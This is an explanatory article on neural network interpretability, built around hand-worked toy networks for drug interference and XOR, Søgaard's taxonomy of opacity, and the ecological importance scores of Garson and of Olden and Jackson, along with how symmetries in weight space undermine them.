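# Why the weights of trained neural networks resist explanation

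## What a trained network is and what reading its weights would mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it. People choose the network's architecture (the number of layers and units and how they connect), but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them until the outputs roughly match a set of examples. Scientists use such networks to screen for anthrax spores, monitor earthquakes under cities and improve the diagnosis of breast cancer. The language models behind chatbots are also neural networks, with billions of weights.

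Anyone who has a trained network's weights and architecture can compute its output for any input, but the weights are nearly useless as an explanation. A file of several billion decimals contains no line listing which symptoms count towards a diagnosis, so researchers who want to know what a network has learned must work it out by other means. The reasons for this, and how far it is unavoidable, are easiest to see by starting with a model whose numbers people can read.

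### From a coefficient to a hidden unit

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how far a patient's pain score will fall from the number of tablets the patient takes of two drugs, A and B. The figures here are invented. Linear regression, the standard statistical method for such a task, might produce this formula from the records of past patients:

fall in pain = 0.5 + 2·A + 1·B

The coefficient 2 means that one more tablet of A goes with a fall two points larger if B stays the same. This holds for every patient at every dose. The coefficient is the input contribution of drug A, which is how much and in which direction that input variable affects the output.

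Even these coefficients need careful reading. A drug's coefficient is far smaller per milligram than per tablet, so its size means little until the inputs share a scale. And if the hospital had always given A and B in equal numbers, coefficients of 3 and 0 would fit the records as well as 2 and 1. Statisticians call such coefficients non-identifiable because the evidence does not determine them uniquely.

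A neural network has hidden units, also called neurons, between its input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and its own constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Now let the two drugs interfere with each other. One tablet of either lowers the pain score by one point, but a patient who takes one of each gets no relief. A linear regression on equal numbers of the four kinds of patient (neither drug, A alone, B alone, both) gives 0.5 + 0·A + 0·B, as if neither drug did anything. A network with two hidden units gets all four right:

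h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

fall in pain = h₁ − 2·h₂

For a patient on A alone, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. For a patient on both, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

Drug A's contribution in this network depends on the doses, because they determine which hidden units are switched on. The first tablet of A adds a full point of relief for a patient who takes no B, but removes a point for a patient who already takes a tablet of B. The weights determine both effects, but no single number drawn from them can express A's contribution. Both weights on the connections leaving A are 1, which might suggest that A helps. Multiplying the weights along each path from A to the output and adding the results gives 1×1 + 1×(−2) = −1, which is correct for the patient already taking B but not for the one taking none.

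The ReLU is responsible for this. Without it, the formula becomes (A + B) − 2(A + B − 1), which simplifies to 2 − A − B. A network without a nonlinear function in its hidden layer "collapses to a linear model", as the lecture slides *Deep Learning* put it. A statistician could also capture the interference in a regression by adding a term for the product of the doses, since A + B − 2·A·B fits all four cases, but the statistician chooses that term and knows what it stands for. In a network, training determines which combinations of inputs the hidden units compute, and no one labels them.

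### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. A number called the random seed fixes these weights and the other random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so the same seed on the same machine should in principle give the same run. The training program also uses a measure of error, called the loss. When the network predicts a number, a common loss is half the square of the difference between the true value and the prediction.

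Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moving the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The textbook chapter *Boosting and Additive Trees* describes steepest descent, the plainest version, as "a very greedy strategy", since each step follows the steepest way down from the current position. The same chapter shows that for squared error the downhill direction for a prediction is the residual (the true value minus the predicted one), so the arithmetic is short.

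Suppose the weight from h₂ to the output in the drug network is −1 instead of the correct −2. A patient who took one tablet of each drug had no relief, so the true value is 0, but the network computes h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 and predicts 2 − 1 = 1. The residual is −1 and the loss is 0.5. Training changes the faulty weight by the step size times the residual times the signal that came along the connection. With a step size of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1, so the weight moves from −1 to −1.1. The prediction for this patient drops to 0.9 and the loss to 0.405.

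Real training changes all the weights at once. The weight from h₁ to the output carried a signal of 2, so it drops by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8, although it was already correct. With both changes, the prediction for the patient on two drugs improves to 0.5. But the same step lowers the prediction for the patient on A alone from the correct value of 1 to 0.8, and later steps must correct this new error. Training repeats such steps many times, usually on small batches of examples.

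In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram plotted the individual weights of a small network during training. He attributes spikes near the end of the plot to "neutral changes" that don't alter the network's overall behaviour. So a change in the weights is weak evidence of a change in the learned rule, the procedure by which the current weights turn input into output.

### Three claims

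The usual case for calling networks opaque rests on three claims, and all of them can be checked on actual networks.

The essay *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) says that machine-learning systems are hard to interpret partly because the rules they learn change during training. Taken literally, the claim is trivial, since the training step worked through above already changed the drug network's answers. It becomes interesting if a network at some point switches from one recognisable method to another, and if someone who had only the finished weights would never know.

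Another claim is that nobody can read an input variable's contribution from the final weights. In *Question about TMultiLayerPerceptron*, a thread on a forum at the physics laboratory CERN, a user asks whether the trained weights can show which variables matter, so as to drop the others. The reply is that the weights give hints but can mislead because the network is nonlinear, and that the derivative of the output with respect to each input would be better. A derivative measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. In the drug network, the derivative with respect to A is +1 at half a tablet of A and no B, and −1 at one tablet of each, so it shows how A matters for only one patient at a time.

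Some researchers are more hopeful about reading the weights. *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, a paper in PeerJ Computer Science, assumes that the output is a weighted sum of the input values, with the weights controlling how much each value contributes. For a ReLU network this is true in a restricted sense. A given input determines which hidden units are on, and the network then follows a linear formula, plus a constant, that also holds for nearby inputs. The formula is 2 − A − B for the patient on both drugs and A + B for the patient on half a tablet of A. The claim that weights resist explanation is therefore stronger, and less plausible, when it is made about a single prediction than about the network as a whole.

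The last claim is that designers find the size of the architecture by experience rather than deriving it in advance. The course slides *Hyperparameter Tuning, Depth, and a Look Ahead* describe choosing the number of layers, and of neurons in each, as a "process of (informed) trial and error", in which the designer compares candidates on a validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* counts part of this as an advantage, because the designer has to find only the right general family of functions and training picks the function. The size of the drug network can be derived. A single ReLU unit cannot produce the pattern of the four patients, because its output can only rise or only fall as its weighted sum grows, but two units are enough. However, this derivation requires knowing the rule beforehand, in which case there is no reason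 to train a network.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and the system itself

People call algorithms opaque for different reasons, some unrelated to weights. Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), and *Fair, transparent and accountable algorithmic decision-making processes* (Lepri, Oliver and colleagues, 2018) paired each with a remedy.

Intentional opacity is secrecy. A company hides its algorithm to protect a valuable product or to stop people from gaming it; *What's happening inside the black box?* gives Google's ranking of web pages as an example of both motives. People choose this opacity, so they can also end it. Lepri and colleagues suggest laws that push decision-makers towards open source systems, though they expect powerful interests to resist. Illiterate opacity occurs when a reader has the code but cannot follow it. Education helps, as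 do independent experts who advise the people affected. Intrinsic opacity remains even when an expert has full access to the system. Lepri and colleagues place deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) under this heading, and the main remedy they report is to use an interpretable model instead, though it may be less accurate. Langer and König (2021), writing about algorithms in personnel management, call intrinsic opacity "system-based opacity".

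Only the intrinsic kind of opacity concerns the weights themselves. Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy about them, and a course in machine learning teaches a reader the technical background, but neither explains what the numbers mean. The category is vague, however. The 2016 essay describes it as a mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world, without identifying which property of a network causes the mismatch. The essay also includes large programs that teams of coders have pieced together from older code, which need not involve any learning.

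Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, offers tighter definitions. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives this output for this input. It is training-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, how the training data produced these weights. The word "experts" excludes illiteracy, and "on inspection" assumes that the experts have the network in front of them, which excludes secrecy. Søgaard illustrates the difference with a doctor who diagnoses cancer. The doctor may point at a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, which explains the diagnosis by the input. Or the doctor may say that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer, which explains it by past experience. (Stein and Raidl write of "learning opacity", a notion that bears on language models followed through training. Whether deep networks can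 give people an understanding of the world is a separate dispute, which Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, takes up.)

### A test for the sources of opacity

To find out which properties make a network opaque, Søgaard takes a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adds one property in the most natural way, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. He rejects the reverse test, which removes a suspected cause from an opaque network to see whether it becomes transparent, because there may be several causes. For example, if a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

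He uses two transparent models. A small decision tree is a set of nested if-else rules, for example one that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. (This is the same kind of pattern as the two drugs.) A small Naive Bayes classifier keeps, for each class, a table of how often each input value occurs in it, and combines these frequencies to reach a verdict. A person can work through either by hand, both the training and the prediction. Søgaard's verdicts on the five properties are these:

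| Property | What it means | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many weights | yes | no |
| Continuity | values vary smoothly, not in discrete steps | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | outputs are not a simple weighted sum of inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | hidden units have no assigned meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | training proceeds batch by batch, in some order | no | yes, unless the result is guaranteed not to depend on the order |

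He illustrates his argument about size with film reviews. A reader can follow a classifier that calls a short review positive because it contains four positive words and two negative ones. In longer reviews, more words matter than anyone can hold in short-term memory, so the reader can no longer follow the decision, even in a model as simple as Naive Bayes. The reader can still follow the training, however, because each number in even a huge Naive Bayes table is a frequency that anyone can recompute from the data.

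Continuity doesn't explain why neural networks are hard to understand, since Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and people find it clear. Nonlinearity doesn't explain it either, because decision trees are nonlinear and people find them clear too. Søgaard also compares a ReLU to an income tax with a threshold. He chains two thresholded formulas to show that a reader can still trace the result, which is x for small inputs, 4x + 3 for medium ones, and 12x + 19 for large ones.

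He addresses instrumentality by answering philosophers who hold that hidden units are opaque because they have no inherent meaning. He replies that a hidden unit is a compound of other variables, like many quantities in science, such as mass (volume times density) and momentum (mass times velocity). Using mass at a node of a small decision tree does not make the tree opaque.

According to the argument about incrementality, how a network reached its final state cannot affect inference-opacity, because a random draw of starting weights could in principle produce the identical network without any training, and two identical networks must be equally easy or hard to understand. Training-opacity does depend on that history. Even a network with two weights has it, because each weight is the product of a long series of small corrections, and nobody stored their order.

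In the drug network, the same two patients can produce different weights depending on their order. Suppose training changes only the two weights into the output, which start at 1 and −1. If the patient on both drugs comes first, the weights move to 0.8 and −1.1, and the patient on A alone then raises the first weight to 0.82. In the reverse order, the patient on A alone causes no change, because the prediction is already right, and the weights end at 0.8 and −1.1. Some incremental methods are not affected by order. Søgaard mentions ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time and arrives at the same tree whatever the order.

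He attributes training-opacity to missing records. With the full training history, he thinks, we could find out what led the network to its function. Developers often save checkpoints, copies of the weights at particular moments, which preserve part of that history. But a complete log would be vastly larger than the network itself, and being able to replay a run would not be enough to explain it.

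### Where the test is open to dispute

Whether size alone makes a model opaque depends on how much transparency one demands. Lepri and colleagues distinguish a model that a person can contemplate all at once from a model in which each part has an intuitive explanation. A Naive Bayes classifier with a billion entries fails the stricter standard but passes the looser one, since every entry is a labeled frequency. Søgaard expects many machine-learning researchers to say that such a model is not opaque, but he disagrees because human memory is limited. His choice is defensible, but the looser standard is the one that matters for input contributions. In a linear regression with a million inputs, each coefficient still has the meaning it had in the hospital formula.

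Nonlinearity alone does not make a network much harder to read either. The drug network has nine numbers, and although none of them gives the contribution of drug A, a reader can work out that contribution at every dose by hand. Reading the weights fails when a network is both large and nonlinear, with thousands of hidden units that each turn on or off depending on the input and alter what the others add up to. A test that adds one property at a time to a small model cannot detect this combined effect.

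Søgaard anticipates the objection and gives two replies. The first is that many networks lack one or more of the five properties, and that other methods that are large, instrumental and incremental, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees that are updated as data arrive), are usually considered transparent. But if size is sufficient for inference-opacity, as he finds, a large random forest is opaque whatever its reputation. His second, stronger reply is that he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque. He proposes as a bold empirical hypothesis that there are none, but admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

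The hypothesis would be easier to test if "small" had a fixed meaning. When a critic objects that a long chain of ReLUs is hard to follow, Søgaard blames the chain's length, which is a form of size. He gives the same answer for hidden units that combine many inputs. "Size" then comes close to meaning whatever exceeds human understanding, which makes the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove. It would be more informative to ask how fast a model becomes unreadable as it grows and whether nonlinear hidden units make that happen sooner, but the test does not address these questions.

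Hidden units are also harder to interpret than the comparison with mass suggests. Physicists defined mass and use it in many settings. Training forms a hidden unit's combination of inputs only to lower the loss, and the combination need not match any human concept. It can even serve several concepts at once, when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons (superposition). Adding a well-understood compound to a decision tree therefore tests a mild version of the property.

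Søgaard's diagnosis does give a usable account of what reading a network's weights would mean. Everything the network computes is explicit, and one could print it out, but people lack a description short enough to grasp. He compares the task to summarising a long novel, where each cut makes the summary easier to take in and more likely to misrepresent the book. A reading of the weights involves the same trade-off between brevity and accuracy. Researchers can sometimes delete 95% of the weights with only a small loss in performance, which keeps the description faithful, but that still leaves 50,000 weights to read in a network of a million.

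## Ranking input variables by the weights of small ecological networks

Ecologists began publishing studies with neural networks in the mid-1990s. They wanted to predict quantities such as trout numbers, but also to learn whether the fish depended on depth, shelter or current. The networks were small, typically with one hidden layer, so it looked possible to rank the inputs by their weights.

Some ecologists judged the importance of variables from the network's output instead of its weights. Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996) trained a network to predict trout abundance from eight environmental variables, then fed it fictitious combinations of values and recorded how the output responded. Elevation came out as the main factor, and the responses resembled field observations. But this method, unlike a score computed from the weights, requires a choice of fictitious values. Özesmi, Özesmi and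 Tan point out in *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* that when one variable changes and the others stay fixed, the level at which they are fixed influences the result.

### Two scores

Garson published the best-known score in 1991. Write w(i,h) for the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v(h) for the weight from that hidden unit to the output. Garson's algorithm multiplies the two weights on each path, drops the sign, and computes what share of the hidden unit's total belongs to each input:

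share of i at h = |w(i,h)·v(h)| / sum over all inputs k of |w(k,h)·v(h)|

An input's importance is its average share over all the hidden units. The importances add up to 100%. They cannot show whether an input raises or lowers the output, because the calculation discards the signs of the weights.

The output weight v(h) multiplies every term in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a chemistry paper, prints the formula with the output weights and then a simplified version without them. The code in *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, part of the NeuralNetTools package for the statistics language R, multiplies by the output weights and then divides them out.

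Another formula goes by the same name. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* computes the shares from the input weights alone and multiplies each share by |v(h)| before adding them up, so the output weight doesn't cancel. The two formulas can give very different results. For positive inputs, the network ReLU(a) + 0.01·ReLU(b) outputs a + 0.01b, which hardly depends on b if the two inputs have similar ranges. The cancelling formula gives each input 50%, while the other gives a 99% and b 1%. But the network ReLU(a) + ReLU(0.01b) has the same output, and both formulas give each of its inputs 50%. Keeping the output weight therefore helps only if the small factor is in the output weight rather than the input weight.

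The connection-weight method, which Olden and Jackson proposed in 2002, keeps the signs and doesn't compute shares:

connection weight of i = sum over all hidden units h of w(i,h)·v(h)

This is the sum that gave −1 for drug A in the hospital's network. If the hidden units are linear, the method is exact, because the sum is then the coefficient of the equivalent linear model. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* uses this fact to compare networks with an older linear technique. With ReLUs, the sum equals the derivative of the output at an input that switches on every hidden unit. If no such input exists, the sum may not correspond to anything the network computes.

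### Two networks worked by hand

Consider the network

output = ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(2a)

with positive inputs. Both hidden units are always on, so the output is 2a + b − 2a = b, and a has no effect at all.

For the hidden unit ReLU(2a + b), Garson's shares are 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, and for ReLU(2a), the whole share goes to a. The averages are 5/6 (83%) for a and 1/6 (17%) for b, so the algorithm ranks a, which is irrelevant, far above b, the only input that matters. Both versions of the formula give this result because both output weights have size 1. Özesmi and colleagues describe a score that divides an input's sum of squared weights by the total for all inputs. Applied to the weights entering the hidden units here, it overstates the importance of a even more, at 8/9 (89%).

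The connection weights method scores the inputs of this network correctly. The score of a is 2×1 + 2×(−1) = 0, and the score of b is 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1. The two paths from a carry large signals that cancel at the output. Garson's algorithm drops the signs before adding, so it counts both signals toward a's importance.

Now take a network in which b has only zero weights:

output = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a)

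The output is the absolute value of a, so it depends only on a, and Garson's algorithm correctly assigns 100% of the importance to a. But the connection weight of a is 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0, the same as that of b, which the network ignores. The two terms cancel in the score but not in the network, because the two hidden units are never on together. When a is positive, only ReLU(a) is on, and the output rises with a. When a is negative, only ReLU(−a) is on, and the output falls as a increases.

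Relationships of this shape are common. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, plot daily electricity demand in Madrid against temperature over more than five years. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning. For each day, they compute the derivative of a trained network's output with respect to temperature, which is negative at low temperatures and positive at high ones. These values could cancel when averaged, hiding the effect of temperature as a connection weight does, so their software also reports the spread of the derivatives and a measure based on their squares. On a standard set of flower measurements, the average derivatives resembled the connection weights, and the squared measure resembled Garson's shares.

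### Trout nests and simulated data

Hand-made networks show that a score can fail, but not how often it fails on trained networks. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on one task, predicting the density of brown trout spawning nests from habitat characteristics. They found derivatives the most useful because they gave the most complete results, followed by a method that varies one input while holding the others fixed. A simplified score computed from the connection weights and a method that disturbs each input in turn both ranked the inputs well but lacked stability. The plain stepwise methods, which add or remove inputs and measure the change in error, did worst.

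In field data, though, nobody knows how much each habitat variable matters, so a comparison of this kind cannot establish which method is accurate. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) raised this objection in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* and instead used Monte Carlo simulation, generating random data from relationships they had fixed in advance so that they could check each method's ranking of the variables against the true one. The connection-weight method reached an average similarity of 0.92 with the true ranking, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's algorithm, the one ecologists used most, did worst. Only the connection-weight method consistently ranked all the variables correctly; the others identified the first few important ones or none.

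This is good evidence against Garson's algorithm, and it fits the first hand-worked network, where the result depended on keeping the signs. Olden and colleagues also say that their conclusions generalise to other data. That is harder to accept, because a method that scores well on one set of simulated relationships may still do badly on a U-shaped one like the Madrid demand curve, where the rising and falling halves can cancel.

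Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, generated data with known linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships (in collinear data, some inputs nearly determine others). Their method ignores the weights and instead randomizes one input at a time, measuring how much worse the network then predicts. It recovered the true order of importance on every data set and did at least as well as ranking inputs by their connection weights.

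All these scores describe the network, which may have learned little about the ecosystem. Özesmi and colleagues report that one of their own networks had a c-index of 0.746 on its training data, where 1 is perfect accuracy and 0.5 is chance. The estimate fell to 0.663 when those data were repeatedly resampled. On an independent data set the c-index was 0.511, barely above chance, so an ecologist could have learned almost nothing about the animals from even a perfect ranking of that network's inputs.

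### Comparing weights with chance

Even an input unrelated to the output ends training with some nonzero weights, and a score alone doesn't show how large a weight chance can produce. Olden and Jackson's randomization test addresses this. Following the description by Özesmi and colleagues, the researcher

- trains a network on the real data and records the product of the two weights along every path from an input through a hidden unit to the output;
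- shuffles the output values among the records, which breaks any link between inputs and output, and trains a new network on the shuffled data;
- repeats the shuffling and training many times, which gives a range of products that arise by chance for each path;
- checks where the real product falls in that range.

If only a few of the shuffled networks give a product as extreme as the real network's, the path counts as statistically significant. The researcher can delete the other paths and draw what is left as a diagram, with thicker lines for larger weights. The pruning matters because Özesmi and colleagues find such diagrams too complicated to give any insight once there are 20 or more variables. The researcher can also apply the test to whole inputs instead of single paths, to see which variables contribute significantly to the predictions.

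The test accounts for chance but doesn't solve the other problems. In ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(2a), both paths from a have products of size 2, compared with 1 for b, and both could easily pass. A diagram of significant paths would then show two thick lines leaving an input that has no effect. Deleting only one of these paths would be worse, because the output would then depend on a.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

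If patients had received equal doses of drugs A and B, the hospital's coefficients would have been undetermined. The same problem arises at a hidden unit. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, ReLU(w₁·a + w₂·b), with its output weight fixed at 1. In the data, a and b are always positive and equal, and the true output is 3a. Any w₁ and w₂ that add up to 3 then predict the output perfectly.

The two connections carry identical signals, so gradient descent always changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and the gap set by the random seed never changes. If they start at 0.5 and −0.3, both must rise by 1.4, and they end at 1.9 and 1.1. With the starting values swapped, they end at 1.1 and 1.9. Garson's share for a is 63% after the first training run and 37% after the second. The connection weights also reverse their order, although the two networks give the same output for every record.

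Real inputs are rarely identical, but many are correlated, as elevation and water temperature are. If b differs from a by 0.01, swapping the weights 1.9 and 1.1 changes the prediction by only 0.008. The data then favour one pair of weights so weakly that measurement errors can outweigh the difference.

A common remedy for unstable weights is to add a penalty on their squares to the loss. *An introduction to artificial neural networks* (Bailer-Jones, Gupta and Singh, 2001) describes this as a way to stop a network from fitting noise. In the example, the penalty favours weights of 1.5 and 1.5, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. Each retraining would then give both inputs about 50%. The ranking becomes stable, but only because of the penalty, and it is still wrong if only input *a* causes the output.

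Derivatives have the same problem. Pizarroso and colleagues argue that the derivatives will be the same whatever the training conditions and the network's structure, as long as the network predicts precisely enough. To check, they trained 50 networks from different random weights at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units) on simulated data. With enough hidden units, the variation in their measures was negligible. But the two networks with swapped weights both predict perfectly and still have different derivatives with respect to a (1.9 and 1.1), because good predictions determine the derivatives only in directions in which the data vary.

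Randomizing an input also forces the network to extrapolate, because it produces combinations that never occurred in training, such as a high a with a low b. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) therefore proposes importance measures that restrict the shuffling. In its tests, extrapolation had little effect on the results for a neural network, so how much it matters depends on the model and the data.

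### Scores that are steadier than weights

Bailer-Jones and colleagues note that retraining a network can produce very different weights but much the same outputs, even when the inputs are not correlated. Some scores computed from the weights may still be more stable than others. Yang, Bagheri and van der Heijden (2021), in *Neural Networks for Latent Budget Analysis of Compositional Data*, accept that each training run produces different weights, but argue that the connection-weight scores are more stable and more plausible.

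In a linear network, a path with weights 2 and 3 and a path with weights 6 and 1 both multiply the input by 6, so both have a connection weight of 6. Two linear networks that give the same output for every input must therefore have the same connection weights, even if their individual weights differ. Yang and colleagues' software uses linear units by default, so this guarantee often applies to its networks.

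The guarantee doesn't hold for networks with ReLUs. The networks ReLU(a + 10) − 10 and ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) both output a for every a between −10 and 10, but the connection weight of a is 1 in the first and 1×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 2 in the second. This difference supports the warning by Pizarroso and colleagues that connection-weight scores depend heavily on the network's structure and starting weights.

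Researchers can make the scores more stable by combining them across many networks. *Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs*, published in January 2026, multiplies the weights along every path through two hidden layers and takes the median over 50 trained networks. The median protects against one odd training run, but not against an error that all 50 share. If every network had learned a U-shaped relationship between a variable and the outcome, that variable's median score could still be near zero.

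Other recent papers also apply the scores without checking them against a known answer. *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil using response surface methodology* (March 2026) comes closest to a check. Its connection weights rank two settings of an oil-extraction process in the same order as the p-values from a separate statistical model of the yield. This agreement supports the scores only weakly, because a p-value measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size.

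Confusion over Garson's formula has also continued. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* (July 2025) keeps the output weight but omits the absolute-value bars. Taken literally, that formula divides by zero for ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(2a), because the output weights 1 and −1 sum to zero. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (April 2026) prints yet another formula under Garson's name, with no separate output weight. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* (2024) uses connection weights but acknowledges that there is no gold standard for measuring importance in neural networks.

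### Reading interactions instead of rankings

The weights may be a better guide to which inputs interact than to how much each one contributes. Two inputs interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, as can happen with two drugs. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that inputs can interact only if their paths meet at a hidden unit before the output. If the paths stay apart until the output, the network only adds their effects.

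Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, scores each pair of inputs at every unit in the first hidden layer and adds up the scores. Each score is the smaller of the pair's two incoming weights, ignoring signs, multiplied by the unit's influence on the output, which the method computes from the sizes of all the later weights, as Garson's does. Using the smaller weight makes sense because two inputs cannot interact at a hidden unit that receives only one of them. In the drug network, h₁ contributes 1×1 and h₂ contributes 1×2, so drugs A and B score 3. In ReLU(a) + 0.01·ReLU(b), no hidden unit receives both inputs, so the score is correctly 0.

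Tsang and colleagues tested the method on data from ten formulas with known interactions, using networks with four hidden layers. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that an interacting pair scores higher than a pair that doesn't interact, so guessing gives 0.5. The method averaged 0.92. A competing method based on decision trees averaged 0.87, and three other statistical methods averaged between 0.70 and 0.76. On real data about house prices in California, the method found a strong interaction between longitude and latitude, as expected, since it takes both to locate a house.

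The results varied with the formula and the architecture. On one formula, the AUC was 0.98 for a plain network but 0.70 for a version with extra parts meant to capture each input's separate effect, because those parts fitted most of a real interaction among three inputs. The method can also report interactions that don't exist. For positive inputs, ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(2a) equals b, so a and b don't interact, but the method gives the pair a score of 1 because both feed into a hidden unit that is always active.

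The method also needs a suitably trained network, so Tsang and colleagues add a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero during training. In an ordinary network nearly every weight is nonzero, so every pair of inputs feeds into some shared hidden unit, and all the inputs would appear to interact if judged by the connections alone.

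## Networks with different weights and the same answers

Retraining a network from a new random seed gives new weights, and the scores that ecologists compute from those weights can change too. How much this matters depends on whether the old and new networks give the same output for every possible input or only for inputs like those in the training data.

### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a function of two inputs whose output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The hospital's two drugs follow this pattern, since either one brings relief but both together bring none. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, quotes McClelland and Rumelhart's remark that "one could almost write a book about the process of solving XOR". Two of the many solutions are

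sum network: ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

difference network: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The sum network is the one from the hospital. In the difference network, one hidden unit is on when a is larger than b, and the other is on when b is larger. The sum network corresponds to the XOR formula "A or B, but not both", and the difference network corresponds to "A without B, or B without A". O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Exercise Solutions* lists the two formulas side by side.

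| Tablets of A | Tablets of B | Sum network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If the training data contain only the first four rows, both networks fit them equally well. But for a patient on half a tablet of each drug, the sum network predicts one point of relief and the difference network predicts none.

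The hospital could easily miss this disagreement. Suppose it tests patients on one tablet of A and a fraction t of a tablet of B. The sum network predicts (1 + t) − 2t = 1 − t, and the difference network also predicts 1 − t. The networks also agree when patients take no A, or when the drugs are exchanged. As long as nobody takes more than one tablet of either drug, the hospital can find out which network is right only by testing patients who take a fraction of a tablet of each.

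The inputs also contribute differently in the two networks. For the patient in the last row, a little more of drug B raises the predicted relief in the sum network and lowers it in the difference network. The connection-weight method gives each drug −1 in the sum network and 0 in the difference network, so two networks with identical training records get different scores.

With four hidden units, the data constrain the network even less. Such a network can add λ times the sum network's output to (1 − λ) times the difference network's output, for any number λ. It then fits all four training records and predicts λ for half a tablet of each drug. If λ is 3, it predicts three points of pain relief, and if λ is −5, it predicts that the pain will get five points worse.

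### Different weights, identical function

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change a network's output for any input. It only changes the order in which the network adds up their signals. A layer of n hidden units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits Hecht-Nielsen with pointing out this symmetry in 1990. It gives about 10^3498 orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units each, compared with at most 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

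Networks that use tanh, an S-shaped nonlinear function, have another symmetry. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit's signs can be reversed independently, and the units can be ordered in H! ways, so a layer of H units has 2^H · H! equivalent settings. Reed and Marks (1999) calculate in *Neural Smithing* that ten hidden units have 3.7 billion.

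Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that a training program could confine its search to a tiny, wedge-shaped fraction of the possible weights. Reed and Marks doubt that this would help gradient descent, which already tends to stay inside the wedge where it starts. They do report an XOR experiment in which the restriction roughly halved the time a randomised search took.

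ReLU networks allow rescaling. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its signal by the same number, and dividing its outgoing weights by that number cancels the change. So the two networks

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

0.1·ReLU(10a) + ReLU(b)

have the same output for every a and b. But if a researcher measures importance by an input's share of the squared input weights, a has 1/(1 + 1) = 50% in the first network and 100/(100 + 1) = 99% in the second. The connection weight of a stays at 1, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

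A penalty on squared weights removes this freedom to rescale. For the hidden unit that receives a, the penalty is proportional to 1² + 1² = 2 in the first network and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01 in the second, so training favours the balanced pair. The penalty does not affect the order of the hidden units, since every order has the same sum of squares.

### When the function determines the weights

Hecht-Nielsen asked whether there were any further symmetries. Sussmann answered the question in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem, which excludes a network if any of its hidden units is redundant in one of these ways:

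- its weight to the output is zero, so it has no effect;
- its incoming weights are all zero, so it only adds a constant;
- its incoming weights and bias equal those of another hidden unit, so one unit could replace both;
- its incoming weights and bias are the exact negatives of another unit's, which for tanh again means that one unit could replace both.

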